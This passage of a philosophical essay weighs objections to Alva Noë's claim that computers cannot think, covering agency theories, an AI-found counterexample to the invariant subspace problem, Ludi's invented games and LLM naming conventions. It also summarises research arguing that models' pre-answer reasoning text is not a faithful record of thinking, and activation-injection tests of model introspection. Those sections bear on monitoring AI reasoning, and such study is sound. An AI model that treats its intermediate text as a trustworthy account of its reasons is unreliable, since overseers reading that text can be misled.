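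O'Regan's "grabbiness", the power of a sudden change to interrupt, is close to Noë's idea of disturbance. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a chair leg and turns round has a crude form of it. Noë would say that the chair leg doesn't disturb the robot as a pebble in a shoe disturbs a person, because the robot doesn't mind. He and O'Regan therefore disagree about where a self that minds things could come from. In 2021 Noë wrote that a theory of the brain that leaves out the person or animal at the start will never get it back in at the end. The same objection applies to O'Regan's robot, but it is a conviction about explanation, which nothing in the sensorimotor theory proves.

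The biologist Johannes Jaeger (2023) gives more of an argument in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. He says that an agent sets its own goals, and that any organism's first goal is to go on existing, a goal it has because it makes itself. He says that people give a program its task, its data and the machine it runs on, and that this is true even of an LLM, whose task is as general as completing phrases.

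Jaeger adds that computers separate software from hardware, so one machine can run many programs, while cells have no such separation. A cell's genes encode the enzymes that read the genes, and those enzymes work only after folding into shape in the cell's fluid. He also contrasts the "small world" of a program, where someone has already put all the data into a definite form, with the "large world" of an organism, which has to work out what its problems are. He allows that a program could simulate a self-making system but doubts that the simulation would be alive, and he predicts that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biology laboratory.

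Jaeger concludes that algorithms have nothing like animal or human cognition. This is close to Noë's conclusion, but someone could accept Jaeger's and still hold that machines think in an unfamiliar way. Jaeger's conclusion also depends on defining agency by self-making, and O'Regan's account of consciousness doesn't require agency in that sense.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, also deny that LLMs are autonomous agents, and call an LLM a "library-that-talks". On their account, an agent is the product of its own activity, generates its own norms or goals, and starts and sustains its interactions with its surroundings. An LLM doesn't make itself, and answering a question doesn't even directly affect it. It also doesn't generate its own norms or goals, and it only partly starts and sustains its interactions.

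But Barandiaran and Almendros don't think this settles what LLMs are. Embodied theorists used to accept that machines could play chess but thought only people could hold an open conversation, because it depended on a bodily common sense that nobody could program. LLMs now hold such conversations and have passed tests of common sense that researchers designed to be hard for them. This also counts against Jaeger, who lists common sense and ambiguity among the things algorithms can't deal with, though it doesn't affect his point about goals. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that people who dismiss LLMs as simple statistical devices will overlook their risks and benefits.

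Barandiaran and Almendros also think that LLMs affect human agency in a way earlier tools did not. A hammer helps someone do what she already means to do. When a writer accepts a program's ending to her half-written sentence, the program has helped to form what she means. They call this kind of action "midtended", and place it closer to forming an intention than to using an instrument. This conflicts with Noë's claim that digital tools are no different from pencils and maps, but it fits his description of the piano rather well. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) calls LLMs "phantoms of our own languaging", to which people have given a machine body, and examines how they are changing the ways people think, speak and write. A writer who lets the program finish her sentences is adapting to it as a beginner adapts to a piano keyboard. She resists, in Noë's sense, when she deletes the program's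 ending and looks for a better one.

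## What did readers object, and how strong are the objections?

Noë's essay spread mostly through blogs. (Roughly) Daily (2024) excerpted it on 29 October, and Labaree introduced his reprint with approval, looking forward to a world in which machines write stock market reports and standard wills. Luka Zurkic defended the essay on the website Daily Philosophy, and the festival HowTheLightGetsIn used the essay's subtitle to introduce Noë to visitors. There seem to be few scholarly replies, and philosophers have argued about the essay mainly in a comment thread.

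*Computers plainly can't think*, a post on the widely read philosophy blog Leiter Reports, drew ten comments. It quoted Noë's passages on disturbance and the piano but left out his comparison with tools, so the commenters argued mostly about whether thinking requires reflection and struggle. The first commenter, a self-described non-professional, could not tell what Noë was arguing and asked what Noë will say in twenty years, when a robot that has taught itself the piano plays Chopin.

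### Thinking without questioning the rules

Siddharth Muthukrishnan took the essay to rest on the premise that nothing thinks or acts unless its first-order actions are inseparable from second-order reflection. He found this premise far too strong. When he is engrossed in a well-specified mathematical problem, he isn't asking whether it is a good problem or whether the rules of mathematics are justified. When he drives, he isn't usually asking whether the rules of the road make sense. Yet he clearly seems to be thinking at those times.

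Noë's qualification that human activity is "at least potentially" a site of conflict helps here, since the mathematician could stop and question what she is doing. Muthukrishnan anticipated this reply and wrote that an LLM can take up such questions too. He said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a recent model, would notice a badly worded problem and ask for clarification. He also asked why the mere possibility of reflection should be essential to thinking, and nobody in the thread answered. One answer might be that someone who could never notice a bad step would only be writing symbols, not following a proof. But this answer only shows that thinking requires an ability to catch mistakes, which is much less than a struggle with the rules.

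In late 2026 an AI system did mathematics of this absorbed kind. When a globe turns, its axis stays where it is. Many transformations in linear algebra similarly keep a smaller part of the space, such as a line or a plane, within itself. Mathematicians call that part an invariant subspace. Every linear transformation of a complex space with finitely many dimensions, at least two, has one. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, the kind most important to mathematical physics, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

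The answer is no. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed "Claude, Anthropic", that constructs an operator with no such subspace. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an internal research model found the proof on 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed it and worked with Claude on the presentation. They also released a version in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. Outside checkers rebuilt the Lean proof for Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), and three separate programs accepted it. The checkers also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces, not just the wider class of Banach spaces, for which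 mathematicians had known the answer since the 1980s.

Claude was working on someone else's problem, under rules that nobody disputed, but it did have to change a method. Nine days before it found the proof, it read a construction that OpenAI had used for a more modest goal. OpenAI's construction keeps the building blocks of the operator apart, while Claude's links copies of the same block by small disturbances. A person who did this would be thinking, even if she had never questioned the rules of proof.

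Noë could say that Anthropic's researchers proved the theorem using Claude, just as a person multiplies using a calculator. This is harder to accept than the claim about the calculator, because the researchers learned the decisive idea from Claude's output.

Noë would have a stronger argument if he pointed to what human mathematicians have at stake. In January 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced the opposite answer to the same problem at a congress in Santiago de Compostela. Within days, a gap in their argument came to light that they couldn't fix. They withdrew the paper and promised not to announce anything further until other specialists had reviewed it. Claude had nothing comparable to lose if its proof failed. But the risk of public failure mainly explains why people take such care over proofs. It doesn't follow that finding a proof without that risk involves no thinking.

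### Whether machines can reflect

Another commenter, apparently the one a later comment calls Chandra, fully agreed with Noë about how people play the piano but found "metaphors, assertions, and lots of lovely prose" instead of arguments for why a machine could not do the reflective part. Cognitive scientists already model how people monitor and control what they do. The commenter suggested that ordinary LLMs approximate fast, automatic thought, while OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem step by step before answering, looks uncannily like slow, deliberate thought. A machine that combined the two would have the entanglement that Noë thinks a machine cannot have.

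The resemblance between such models' intermediate text and thinking may mislead. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to stop treating the text that the models produce before answering as a record of thinking. Their main evidence comes from models trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, the steps a standard search program took to solve it, and the resulting path. The researchers then trained other models on examples that paired each maze and its correct path with the steps for a different maze. These models did as well as the first or better. The intermediate text evidently helped in some way other than by stating the reasons for the answer. In a separate study, people who saw a model's intermediate text were more likely to accept its wrong answers.

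So "aha" or "wait" in a model's output is poor evidence that the model has noticed something, and no evidence that it hasn't. The maze models are much simpler than a general LLM, and Kambhampati and colleagues admit that the pages of text a large model produces are hard to check. Their warning is about what a reader can learn from the text. To find out whether anything inside a model keeps track of the model's own states, researchers have to intervene inside it.

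Anthropic's experiments, first published in 2025, do that. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's internal activity after a request such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern representing dust. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. He counted a trial as a success only if the model answered yes before using the word and then named the concept correctly, because a model that had already used the word might have inferred the injection from its own output.

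At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials where Lindsey injected nothing, it never reported an injection. The injections also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions. In another test, he inserted the word "bread" into the model's response where it made no sense, and the model later said the word was an accident. When he also injected the pattern for bread at an earlier point, the model accepted the word as its own. It seems to have checked the word against its earlier internal state, which is a small case of one process in a machine monitoring another.

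Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail, that the mechanism may be shallow, and that the results don't establish whether a model has experiences. The models may have invented some of the details they added, such as that a thought felt intrusive. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two large open models with 821 concepts. At its best setting, one of them, Qwen, reported an injection in 54% of its usable replies, but it never named the right concept in more than 14%. Three-quarters of its wrong answers were "apple". Injections also sometimes led it to say that it felt as though it had hands, though less often than it reported injected thoughts at the same settings. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying it.

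A walker with a pebble in her shoe is often in the same position, since she feels that something is wrong before she knows what. But her foot hurts, and nothing in these experiments suggests that an injected pattern bothers a model. The experiments do contradict the claim that machines cannot reflect on what they do, since some can, in the thin sense of detecting and reporting some of their own states, though unreliably.

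### Struggle and desire

A commenter whom others address as John replied that the thread had misread Noë. He said the point was that doing things is not *difficult* for a machine as it is for us, not that machines cannot reflect, though he thought they plainly could not. A pianist struggles to get her posture right and make her two hands work together. She may rage at the piano or at herself, and she feels pride or shame at how others see her. John did not know what it would mean to program all this into a machine, but he thought it would take much more than reflective control.

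Noë's critic answered that finding something difficult is a way of reflecting on it. A machine that wrote its own program for learning the piano might rate its tasks and discover that Bach is hard and Busoni "diabolical". The critic accepted that the machine might not feel frustration, but asked why it couldn't find the task difficult.

John then based his case on desire. He argued that people struggle because they want to succeed, and that a machine can no more want to win at chess than it can want to eat. Only something that takes in food for nourishment, and whose way of being depends on that need, could want to eat. The desire to win at chess, he said, comes from our life with other people, and frustration is part of it as hunger is part of wanting to eat. The critic conceded that nobody has explained what a machine's desire would be, but pointed out that this doesn't help us determine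 whether a machine can play the piano.

John's version is the best defence of Noë in the thread. It accounts for the nauseated child, and it doesn't depend on anything the introspection experiments could refute. But his two examples support different conclusions, because hunger depends on metabolism, while he traces the wish to win at chess to social life. Like Jonas, he doesn't show that only a creature with a metabolism can have such a wish. Another commenter raised a simpler doubt. If the argument is that all thinkers have emotions and computers have none, it has to explain the common observation that people sometimes think better when they are less emotional.

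### Shellfish

Shane M. Wilkins asked what Noë would say about other animals. Shellfish cognition presumably isn't entangled with reflection, yet something must go on between what a shellfish perceives and what it does. For example, a scallop that detects a starfish claps its shells together and swims away without reflecting on whether it should.

The last comment in the thread suggested an Aristotelian reply, on which animals perceive and desire but do not reflect. The scallop would then have no cognition, if "cognition" means activity that also allows for reflection. This reply is consistent, but it fits badly with Noë's 2014 praise of the amoeba's intelligence. An amoeba does not criticise its own performance, so if intelligence required reflection, the amoeba would be no more intelligent than a computer. If having needs is enough for intelligence, the amoeba is intelligent, but so is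 a pianist who has never pushed back against anything.

Noë could avoid the difficulty by arguing that every mind requires a living creature's concern for how things go, and that a human mind also requires reflection. Both the scallop and the pianist would then have minds, and computers would fail the first requirement. This seems the most sensible reading of his work as a whole.

### Pencils and obedient machines

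Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines* pairs Zurkic's defence of Noë with a reply by Andreas Matthias. Zurkic follows the essay closely when he writes that machines "can't be bothered" because they don't experience the world, and that they have no purpose without our instructions. He goes further than Noë by inferring that the fear of thinking machines is groundless, since nobody can manufacture a replica of the human mind.

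Matthias objects first to the comparison with pencils, which have existed for a very long time without sparking an AI revolution. No pencil or shoe has answered a question, explained a subject at several levels of difficulty or written a haiku about a flower after rain, as Microsoft's Copilot did for him. He also asked Copilot how having bright red bedroom walls might affect his sleep, and it replied that red can raise the heart rate and make it harder to relax. Copilot has no body, but it had learned from text written by people who have one.

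Matthias doesn't conclude that Copilot understands any of this. He says that LLMs only string words together, but that a pretence of understanding which stands up to examination is as good in practice as the real thing. Nobody in a coffee shop looks inside the head of the person opposite to check for understanding. His objection leaves Noë's main claim standing, because Noë can grant that an LLM does things no pencil does and still call it a tool. But it weakens Noë's statement that "the digital is no different" from pencils and maps. That comparison is persuasive largely because everyone accepts that pencils produce nothing until somebody moves them across the page. Readers who are tempted to think that LLMs do produce something by themselves need a further reason not to.

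The second objection is that AI can be dangerous without replicating a mind. People fear atomic bombs and spiders without thinking that either replicates one. Mechanical looms put weavers out of work because machine-made cloth, though worse, was good enough, and Matthias thinks the same may happen to translators and office workers. Zurkic remarks that AI depends on our instructions, and Matthias answers that the soldiers of Hitler's armies also acted on instructions. If robots become dangerous, he expects it to be because they obey some dictator without limit, not because they have become independent.

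The soldiers are an imperfect comparison, because they were afraid and hungry and had their own reasons to obey. But the point about danger is right, and it defeats Zurkic's inference. It doesn't count against Noë, who never denied that AI is dangerous. Zurkic also softened his position in his closing comment. His article had said that AI would not fundamentally affect our personal interactions, but the comment called it certain that AI will reshape the way we communicate.

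### New games and new words

Noë calls it a "telling fact" that computers make no new games and invent no new language. The claim about games was false well before he wrote it. In the late 2000s the researcher Cameron Browne built Ludi, a program that made new board games by combining and altering the rules of old ones. Ludi played each new game against itself and scored it on features such as how evenly matched the two sides were and how often play ended in a draw. One of its games, Yavalath, went on sale in 2009. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagons. A player who gets four in a row wins, but a player who gets three in a row without making four loses. A player can therefore sometimes threaten a four that the opponent can block only by completing a losing three.

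The evidence about language is more modest. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether groups of LLMs would agree on a name without being told which to choose. In the standard version, 24 copies of a model interacted in random pairs. Each copy picked a "name" from a list of ten letters, gaining points if its partner picked the same one and losing points if not. It had a record of its last five interactions but was not told that it belonged to a larger group. At first the pairs rarely matched. With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round, and the fourth took longer. Some letters won more often than others, even when individual copies had shown no initial preference.

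This is a shared convention, which every language needs, but it is far from a language, because the models chose letters from a list and never had to use them to mean anything. The later results give Noë some support. He says that human speakers keep questioning and changing their words, but once a group of models had agreed on a letter, it kept using that letter indefinitely unless the experimenters added enough members whose choices were fixed in advance to a different one. However, Ashery and colleagues had given the models no reason to change, because a player that broke with the group would only have lost points.

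Noë could reply that the concerns behind both projects were human. Browne wanted games that people would enjoy, and he chose Ludi's measures of quality by testing what players liked. Ashery and colleagues decided that matching would earn points and drew up the list of letters. Ludi had no wish to play Yavalath, and presumably no model cared which letter won. All this is plausible, but Noë offered the absence of new games as a "telling fact", a sign that computers have no concerns of their own. If a new game from a computer only reveals its programmer's concerns, then the absence of new games isn't evidence that computers lack concerns, and he has to establish that in some other way.
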